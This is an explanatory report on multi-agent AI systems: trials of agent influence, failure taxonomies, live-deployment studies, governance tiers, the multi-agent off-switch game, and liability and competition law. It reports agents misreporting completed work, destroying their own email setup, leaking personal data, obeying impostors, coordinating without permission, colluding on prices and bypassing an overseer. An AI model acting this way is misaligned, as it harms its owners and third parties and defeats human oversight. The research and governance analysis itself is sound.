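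The researchers modelled their web page and video on official material that gave no costs or timetable. People in early tests kept asking about both, so the researchers added the information to the agents' brief. In the main experiment, funding was the most common specific concern that people raised with Flo. A city that briefed the agent only from its own material would have left it unable to answer this concern, even though everything the agent said could have been true. Flo and Gustavo kept closely to their brief, and the few times they went beyond it, the information was correct.

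An agent's brief also affects which subjects come up in conversation. Gustavo's brief was to encourage people to consider others, and about 82% of its messages mentioned social benefits or the people who might receive them. Some participants found the agents neutral, but others complained that the agents favoured the project, and one called the AI a "salesperson". Eight people said, unprompted, that the agents flattered them or agreed too easily.

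Among participants, 97% of those who saw the video and 95% of those who read the web page approved the plan, while newspaper readers' comments on the real project were almost all negative. This contrast doesn't prove that the agents persuaded anyone, because people who write comments may be unusually hostile and participants in Britain would not lose any parking. Everybody also had access to the same two agents with the same instructions, so Hausladen and colleagues could not measure how many votes different instructions would have changed.

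They did present the same facts in two ways, as a web page and as a video. Participants who read the web page were more likely to remember that the trees would replace parking, while those who watched the video remembered more about the environmental benefits. The votes hardly differed between the two groups.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is a stronger test of influence. In this trial, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent's help. The work required decisions with more than one reasonable answer, and Anthropic randomly chose which of two options the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored the agent.

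These were experts working in their own field, so there is little reason to expect residents to be harder to influence on a subject they have only just read about. A city could measure the effect before a vote by giving one test group an agent briefed by the planners and a second group an agent briefed by the plan's opponents. If the two groups voted differently, the brief would partly determine the result.

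## Observation: agent groups in live use

In a trial, people use an agent for one task under rules the researchers chose. In live use, agents can run for weeks, keep what they learned and interact with people their owners didn't expect. Researchers study these agents by reading the records they leave, or by setting them up in realistic conditions and watching. Both methods can establish that a failure happened, but they usually lack a comparison group, which makes the cause harder to identify.

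### Labelling the records

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify the failures of agent groups. The researchers first read 150 execution records closely, each containing the messages and actions in a run, and grouped similar problems into categories. Experts separately labelled some of the same records, compared their labels and revised the category definitions. A language model then helped apply the final categories to more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for building agent groups.

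The list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements; stepping outside an assigned role; repeating finished steps; losing earlier parts of the conversation; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking about something unclear; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
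| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Suppose the cold store's agent learns that the power line has shrunk. If it doesn't tell the other agents, it is withholding information. If it tells them and they keep to the old plan, they are ignoring its input. System design accounted for the largest share of the labels, and misalignment between agents for about a third. All the agents in a run were working on one task for one user, so "misalignment" here doesn't mean a conflict of interest.

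To measure how well the experts agreed, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If two people would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 94% of the time, *κ* is (0.94 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.88. Cemri and colleagues reported this high value, but their experts had refined the definitions together, so other people might apply the same list less consistently. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded the information they shared, and a version of kappa for larger groups was only 0.398. With the same rate of chance agreement, that would mean agreeing about 70% of the time. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several language models could also disagree about why a group had failed, even when they saw the same answer and the same correct solution.

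Correctly labeling an error still doesn't show that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to agents running newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in half of the successful ones, so runs often succeeded despite the error.

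The list also leaves out failures with no outward sign, as *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out. If a group writes a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw, its work looks successful in the record.

### What newer systems have overtaken

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied frameworks such as AG2 and ChatDev on benchmarks, not systems that companies relied on. Their records therefore don't strictly come from live use, and because the models are now old, the frequency of each failure is a poor guide to current systems.

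One of their starting points was that groups of agents often gained very little over single agents on popular benchmarks. That no longer holds in general, because teams have made large gains on tasks that divide well. Newer models have also overcome some of the difficulties with shared work, as the higher merge rates in Anthropic's game-building experiment show.

Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model and found that the main remaining errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking incorrectly. Every extra exchange gives agents another chance to ignore input, so the first error doesn't necessarily mean that consultation made the agents worse at listening.

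*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes tests in which agents looked for the causes of faults in cloud software. The main failures persisted across models of different ability. Changing the prompts did not eliminate communication failures, but a richer communication protocol reduced them by up to 15 percentage points. Therefore, a better model may not make up for a protocol that leaves out information the agents need.

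### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed six agents in a setting much closer to daily life. The agents ran in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants, with two using Claude Opus 4.6 and four using Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, chat server access, and memory files it could edit. Each agent's owner set it up and had authority over it, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

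Several failures arose because an agent served one person while dealing with others. In one case, a researcher gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the secret. Ash later revealed publicly that a secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after more pressure it reset its whole email program, lost access to its own mail and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to set up the program again.

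Agents also gave away other people's information. Ash sent a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but handed over the entire email that contained it, along with bank and medical details.

Owners sometimes paid for work they hadn't requested. A non-owner asked two agents to respond to each other, and they kept talking for about an hour. In other cases, agents started background programs with no end date and reported that the job was complete. One series of exchanges used so much storage that the owner's email server stopped working.

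Ash also failed to verify its owner's identity reliably. It refused an impostor in one conversation but accepted the same person as its owner in a new one, where it no longer had the earlier exchange. It then deleted its own memory files. After the two weeks ended, a researcher again posed as the owner and persuaded Ash to email its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

### Whom an agent serves

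Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these cases to the agents' lack of a stakeholder model, a clear representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The agents' instructions named an owner, but the agents tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully.

Part of the difficulty is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and other people's messages as text in the same context, and has no reliable way to verify who wrote what. On the power line, the hospital's agent has to read the cold store's messages to negotiate, but it must not treat them as orders. Even if it understood the hospital's needs perfectly, it could still fail by giving up its block because the cold store's agent insisted.

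The company that supplies the model can also affect what an agent does. When researchers asked one of the Kimi agents about a Hong Kong court case, its answers repeatedly broke off with an unexplained error. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's provider. The agent's owner had not chosen the restriction and could not see it in the agent's instructions.

Some agents helped one another. One that had learned to download research papers taught another how, and together they worked out why the initial instructions failed on the second agent's machine. The first agent also warned the second about a researcher's suspicious requests. The second promised to refuse them in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory files, so the agent might not have kept it.

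The same two agents rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. They then confirmed their decision by messaging one of the accounts reported stolen. Their conclusion was correct, but a thief controlling that account would have given the same reassurance. The agents' agreement added little support for the conclusion because both relied on the same source.

These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving several people direct access to an agent, and they placed few limits on what the agents could do. They also did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The agents did resist some attacks, including more than 14 versions of one attempt to get around their restrictions. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides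 little evidence about how such a group would behave on its own.

### Taking the other side's word

In *Agents of Chaos*, most of the problems came from people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that dealt with other principals' agents. The study used isolated test environments rather than live systems, but analysed the records much as Cemri and colleagues did. It covered 488 scenarios, including legal work, online sales and contract negotiations, in more than 2,500 runs with models including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

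The researchers found no case in which an agent, on its own initiative, checked another agent's factual claim by going back to a source. In some scenarios this would have been difficult because only one agent could browse the web. But agents also failed to act on contradictions they had already noticed. One shopping agent saw that a merchant claimed to be out of stock while a warehouse record showed available units, and it still gave up on the purchase.

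Agents also often failed to ask for information. Whether they contacted another agent depended mainly on whether their instructions mentioned that it held the missing documents. Some never looked for help and then reported that nobody had provided the documents.

Agents could reach a good result and still behave badly. In one dispute over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements left possible joint gains unused, which an evaluator would have missed by checking only that both sides had filed the same contract.

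Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automated labelling, so they may have missed some failures. They also ran each company's models with particular software, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the models from those of the software. They therefore claim to show which failures occur, but not how common each one is.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Large groups can also succeed. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that in these equations a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

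OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work proceeded:

1. **Divide.** Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
2. **Redirect.** Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.
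3. **Share.** Agents could send messages within their own group. Staff used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.
4. **Check.** The agents found a proof after about 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

During the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. The ratio, about 48,000 tokens per message, suggests that they spent most of their effort on their own reasoning. The groups varied in size, but OpenAI's account doesn't compare their results or mention a group that worked without messages, so we can't tell how much communicating helped. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

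OpenAI owned all the agents, so it could move them, change their instructions and share one group's ideas with another without asking permission. If the agents on the power line worked this way, the operator could read the depot's private plans and order the cold store to give up its block.

The agents also shared one goal. OpenAI wanted the true answer, whichever it was, so the groups working on opposite versions of the problem were not opponents like a buyer and a seller. A group that failed lost nothing of its own. By contrast, the cold store may lose its food when the depot wins a block of power.

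Finally, a computer could check the answer, so nobody had to trust the agents that wrote it. Thousands of agents could follow bad ideas as long as one group found a valid proof. No such check can show whether keeping food cold matters more than running buses on time. A computer can confirm that a plan stays within the line's capacity, but the parties still have to decide whether to accept it. They also can't try thousands of plans on a real network and keep the one that works, and the line's capacity may change while they decide.

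The proof led to a dispute among people over who deserved credit. Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems. The Lean check could show that the proof was correct, but it couldn't settle the dispute. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models.

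### Safe members and unsafe groups

Agents can coordinate when they should not, even if they all have the same owner. In security tests in 2026, agents that were meant to work separately coordinated without permission. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) infers that a group of agents is not necessarily safe just because each agent is.

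Suppose each of the four agents on the power line obeys a rule never to take more than one block. Each passes a test on its own, but together they overload the line, which can carry only three blocks. A group can likewise carry out a harmful task if each agent receives a part that looks harmless.

The evidence from the 2026 tests is incomplete. Anderson notes that the agents that found one another may already have been looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group encouraged bad behaviour but did not create it. Tests of single agents can't measure either effect.

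### Agents from different organisations

There are few documented cases of language-model agents from several organisations making a decision together in live use. The best-documented examples of automated coordination between organisations still involve older programs, such as those that traded shares or exchanged forecasts between utilities in the Pacific Northwest.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The survey covered 86 systems that were in regular use or a pilot phase. Of these, 92.5% served people and about 8% served other software, which could belong to the same company. About two-thirds took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Developers often kept their agents simple to make them more reliable.

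The survey relied partly on the researchers' own professional networks and ended in October 2025. Since then, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have launched personal agents, which gives people more opportunities to have their agents deal with other people's agents. But when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, deliberate connections between agents were still rare outside software development.

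Agents with different owners already meet in less organised ways. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to Shapira and colleagues. After Ash posted there about the deleted email, an agent from outside the laboratory accused it of stealing a password and added Ash to a list of "arrests". The two agents had no shared rules for deciding whether the accusation was fair, and Ash's owner learned of the accusation only because acquaintances happened to notice it.

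## Rules, responsibility and control

When agents from several organisations make a harmful decision together, the organisation that notices the problem may have no power to fix it. Reid and colleagues built their framework for the Australian government around this difficulty. It sorts groups of agents into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact without a common authority.

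### The power line in each tier

Suppose the network operator itself runs all four agents on the power line. It can read every message, rewrite any agent's instructions, switch any agent off and test all four together before the summer. Some harms, such as an overload to which all four agents contribute, may still not be the fault of any single agent. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and responsibility for it can be assigned only to the group as a whole. The operator can also leave this tier without noticing if, for example, a bus company starts using its own agent to book charging at the depot, because the system then includes an agent that the operator doesn't control.

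Under federated governance, the hospital, the cold store, the depot and the landlord each run their own agent. The parties sign an agreement, and their agents exchange messages through a shared platform. Each party can inspect, change and stop only its own agent. The platform's manager can compare bids and suspend an agent, but cannot read its reasoning or rewrite its instructions. The parties may also use the same words differently. In one of Reid's examples, two agents share an order form with the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, while the supplier's reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

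Suppose the depot fails to get a block and its agent searches the internet for battery owners with power to sell. It finds other agents but can't tell who runs them or whether the batteries exist. The depot can stop its own agent, but nobody can ban a fraudulent seller everywhere.

| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect an agent | The organisation in charge | Its owner; the platform sees shared messages | Its owner |
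| Who can change it | The organisation in charge | Its owner | Its owner |
| Who can stop it | The organisation in charge | Its owner; the platform can shut it out | Its owner, unless copies have escaped |
| What nobody in the tier can fix alone | Models whose reasoning people can no longer read | Harmful patterns across all the parties; incompatible products from different suppliers | Fake identities, runaway copies and faults that spread between platforms |

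### Identity and records

Most controls depend on knowing whose agent did what. A single organisation can use existing technology to give every running copy its own identity and a named owner. An account name alone is not enough to identify an agent. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

In a federated system, each party can sign the record of its own agent's actions, and a shared identity system can link the records. A signature shows that the party stands by the record, but the record may still be false. Sharing records may also expose business secrets. Cryptographic methods can reduce this risk by letting an agent prove, for instance, that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

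Open environments lack a trusted body to issue identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare the problem to website encryption, which became nearly universal after an organisation called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Agents have no equivalent. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because no central office can warn everyone who might rely on it. Identities that expire quickly limit the damage but are awkward for agents that run for months.

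Records should also show where information came from. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with the list's name, which others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A note of who created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake.

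### Limits on action

Human approval is the most obvious limit on agents, but it is slow. If four agents each submit a bid every five minutes, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each bid would need 96 minutes to check the 48 bids produced in an hour. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload, reserving human review for serious or irreversible actions, and adding known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. When the queue is too long, the organisation has to slow the agents down or hire more reviewers.

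An agent also needs to check its authority when it commits to a deal, not only when it starts negotiating. In another of Reid's examples, a buyer allows an agent to spend $20,000 but lowers the limit to $10,000 during the talks. The agent checked only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Liu built such changes into 30% of the situations in a test of negotiating agents. Depending on the model, agents made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of all runs. Liu tried remedies on one model, and neither different instructions nor a software safeguard made the agent much more faithful overall.

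A cooling-off period can let people undo some mistakes, but it works better for an order of computers than for electricity that the buyer uses at once. The power line needs limits that apply before the electricity is used, such as a cap on each party's share.

The platform can also pause trading when total demand passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't exploit it. However, the parties can't easily challenge a rule they can't see. An independent auditor with access to the threshold would partly solve this.

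In open environments, an organisation can protect itself by giving its agent a very narrow job, such as answering questions from a product catalogue. The agent then has few ways to do harm, but it also can't solve unusual problems. Under such limits, the depot's agent could safely report battery prices but couldn't buy power.

### Entry rules and reputation

A federated platform can require new agents to pass joint tests with the existing ones. The parties can also agree on rules of conduct, what important terms mean and who settles disputes. However, rigorous tests cost money, so a rule meant to keep out unsafe agents could also exclude a small housing association that can't afford the testing.

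Official guidance so far deals mainly with individual agents. Singapore published a framework in January 2026, and Australia's cyber security agency issued advice with its Five Eyes intelligence partners. Standards for how agents deal with each other are less settled, and suppliers may adopt incompatible ones. Payment companies have moved faster than most. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase.

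Where entry is open, agents may have to rely on reputation. A dishonest owner can defeat a simple rating system by registering many agents that praise one another (a Sybil attack). On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Counting each person's agents as a single voice would help, but it requires identity checks that are hard to carry out on a large scale. Language models that summarise ratings also tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that solves both problems.

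### Stopping a group

Switching off an orchestrator does not necessarily stop the agents it has started. A single organisation can require the orchestrator to pass on the stop command and give every agent an expiry time in case the command fails. On a federated platform, the manager can suspend all participants at once. In open environments, a full stop would need many platforms to coordinate. No organisation has brought them together to plan for this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted everyone else's business.

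A stop procedure also needs a safe fallback. If all four agents on the power line stop, the patients and the frozen food still need electricity. The parties could agree in advance that the hospital keeps its block and the others take turns using the rest.

### When each agent accepts correction but the group does not

A stop procedure may also depend on the agents' cooperation. An agent is corrigible if it lets people with legitimate authority correct it or switch it off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents from submissive ones, which obey anyone, including someone malicious.

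The standard model of corrigibility is the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). An agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether its action would help, it has reason to wait because the person may know better. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied versions with two agents that can always ask for supervision. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents that would each wait if acting alone may refuse to wait as a group.

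Their model assumes that the person knows the true value *u* of an action but sometimes makes mistakes. The person approves the action with probability

*e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)*

Here *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *β* = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the agent waits when *μ* is between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. When *σ* and *β* are both 1, that range is −0.5 to 0.5. If *μ* is above the range, the agent acts without permission, and if *μ* is below it, the agent switches itself off.

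In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. The table gives the value that agent 1 expects, followed by the value that agent 2 expects:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
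|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). Agent 2 makes the same choice when agent 1 is off, so each is corrigible on its own. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Both therefore bypass the manager, although each expects a better result if both wait.

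The reason is that each agent regards the other's campaign as a probable loss. If an agent waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as launching, because the manager could choose any result the agent could have produced.

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Each agent then faces the same choice whatever the other does. A small bonus for acting together is enough to make this result fail. For example, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when it is alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If acting together adds 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 once the other agent acts, so it no longer waits.

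The model has one human overseer, and all the parties receive the same actual payoff. The agents choose at the same time without communicating, and each knows what the other believes. The examples have two agents and don't use language models. The ad agents also started close to the limit, so the example shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining two actions, and expect groups with several principals to be harder to control.

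In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used the example of two rival countries whose agents respond to a cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both agents wait for their governments and 3 if neither does. If only one waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Both agents can safely wait if each is sure that the other will, so a trustworthy shared procedure could solve the problem. Such a procedure wouldn't help the advertising agents, because agent 1 prefers to launch even when agent 2 waits.

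All these agents can ignore the overseer. A circuit breaker that physically limits the power line works even if they do, so it is safer than relying on them to accept correction.

### Whom an agent's deal binds

A deal made by an AI agent raises the legal question of who must honour it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing US law does not allow anyone to hold an agent itself legally responsible. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, sees this as the central problem with agents that control money.

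A contract made by AI agents can be valid even if no person reviews it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two programs form such a contract. Federal law adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. Under Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, a party can't escape a contract just because no human checked the automated steps. EU law requires member states to allow electronic contracts but mostly leaves the question of whom they bind to national law. A 2024 United Nations model law would generally attribute an automated system's actions to the person using it, but it has no force in a country until that country adopts it.

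These rules are less clear about an agent that exceeds its instructions. Courts can ask what a human representative was allowed to do and what the other side could reasonably believe, but when the agent is software, evidence of the principal's instructions may be missing. For example, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes one response, an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them.

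A Singapore case shows why older precedents may not settle the matter. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled that the contracts were valid. To judge whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew. That approach is harder to apply to a language-model agent, whose programmer may never have considered anything like the deal it made.

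US proposals would add duties for agents or create new legal entities to take responsibility for them. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that they act like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a new type of company designed for agents. People harmed by an agent could sue such a company, but they would get little unless it had to hold enough money or insurance.

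### Liability when no single agent erred

The agents on the power line could each follow their instructions and still cause a blackout together, spoiling the cold store's food and making a tenant ill from the heat. Liability under ordinary negligence law depends on who failed to take reasonable care, and possibly nobody did. Or it may have been careless to connect the agents without testing them as a group, in which case the platform or the parties that approved the connection could be liable.

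Product liability can depend on whether a product was defective, rather than on whether someone was careless. A new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product and requires courts to consider how other connected products could foreseeably affect it, which is useful when the fault lies in an interaction. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still apply in early December. It protects individuals and excludes property used only for business. The tenant could therefore have a claim, but the cold store couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its food. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

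Australian consumer law also counts software as goods and makes manufacturers liable for safety defects. But when carelessness causes financial loss, Australian courts usually divide responsibility among those at fault, and each pays only its own share. A victim may therefore not recover the share of a party that is bankrupt or can't be found. In the US, the rules differ between states, and courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who pays when agents harm consumers wide open.

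Rather than wait for the courts, the four parties could assign responsibility to particular roles beforehand, as Reid and colleagues suggest, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake. They could also pay into a fund that covers losses from a shared failure. The cold store would get its money sooner, but each party would have a little less reason to prevent accidents, since the others would share the cost.

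### Price alignment without an agreement

Competition law in the EU, the US and Australia generally distinguishes between firms that coordinate and firms that react to one another independently. In the experiments where agents kept prices high, some agreed on minimum prices in private messages, while others only matched public prices. If real sellers' agents exchanged such messages, the sellers would seriously risk breaking the law. Matching public prices is usually lawful, although customers may pay just as much.

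In the EU, the ban covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Courts allow a firm to adapt independently to its rivals, and treat parallel prices as proof of collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines make firms responsible for their pricing algorithms much as they are for employees, so a firm can't escape liability just by blaming its software. Since 2017, Australia has banned concerted practices that substantially lessen competition, but it also allows independent price matching.

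US federal law against price fixing requires an agreement, and parallel pricing alone doesn't prove one. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by licensing the same pricing software. Some states have gone further, including California, which since January 2026 has specifically banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and has made such cases easier to bring. It is unclear whether the California law would cover two shops whose separate agents happen to use the same language model.

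Banning all price alignment would be simpler, but it would also catch innocent firms. In a heatwave, for example, every battery owner on the power line may raise prices because electricity is scarce. It is also harder for a judge to order firms to ignore prices that everyone can see than to order them to stop exchanging messages.

A marketplace can set stricter rules than the law does. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for synchronised price changes and suspending the agents involved. To avoid punishing sellers who raise prices because of a real shortage, the marketplace would also need to compare prices with costs, which sellers may not want to disclose.

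### Who chooses the rules and who can appeal

A decision can be lawful and still seem illegitimate to the people it affects. On the power line, the choice between an auction and a rota largely determines who gets power, before any agent sends a message. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly argues that when agents serve several principals, somebody has to make a value judgement about whose interests come first.

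If the four organisations choose the rule by vote, the tenants have no say, because the landlord votes for the building. Giving them an agent would help only if it represented their needs accurately and was capable enough to deal with the other agents. Letting a tenants' representative help choose the rule might do more, since it doesn't require every tenant to use an agent. People also need to be able to report urgent needs by telephone.

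Appeals are difficult when a decision lasts only an hour. A tenant who depends on medical equipment can't wait for a hearing next month, so a human operator must be able to override the agents immediately. A later review can decide whether the rule should change. The reviewer needs the agents' records and the power to order compensation or a new rule, and should not work for a party that benefited from the decision.

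The EU's data protection law lets people contest certain important decisions that a computer makes about them using personal data. This right may not cover a decision to cut off a whole building if the decision uses no information about individual tenants.

### One authority or many

The case for a central authority is strongest where failures involve more than one organisation. A regulator could collect records from all the parties, order all the agents to stop, and require every agent to have a verified owner. It could also protect people the agents' owners have no reason to consider, such as tenants or the customers of colluding sellers. And it would give people one place to complain.

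The best objection to a central authority is that its mistakes affect everyone. It may know little about local needs, and powerful companies may influence it. Agents can also operate across borders more easily than a national regulator can.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations without a central manager or private ownership. The successful ones tended to have clear membership and rules that suited local conditions, which users could help change. Their members also monitored one another, punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Ostrom used the term "polycentric" for arrangements with several independent centres of authority.

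The four parties could follow this model by agreeing on priorities each spring and letting everyone see the meter readings. A party that took too much power would get a warning, then lose priority, then lose access for a time. The parties know better than a distant regulator how long food stays frozen or when buses must leave. Other groups could try different rules, so one bad rule wouldn't affect every power line.

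The most serious objection is that the people in Ostrom's communities knew one another and expected to live with the results. An agent's owner can return under a new name, which makes punishment less effective. Self-government can also serve members well at the expense of outsiders. A cartel, for example, has many of the features of a successful community, because its sellers monitor one another and punish price cuts.

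The two approaches can be combined. International air travel works because national authorities follow common rules while each controls its own airspace. On the power line, a regulator could guarantee every home a minimum supply and hear appeals, while the four parties divided the remaining power themselves. But when several bodies share responsibility, a tenant without power may have to find out which of them can order it restored.
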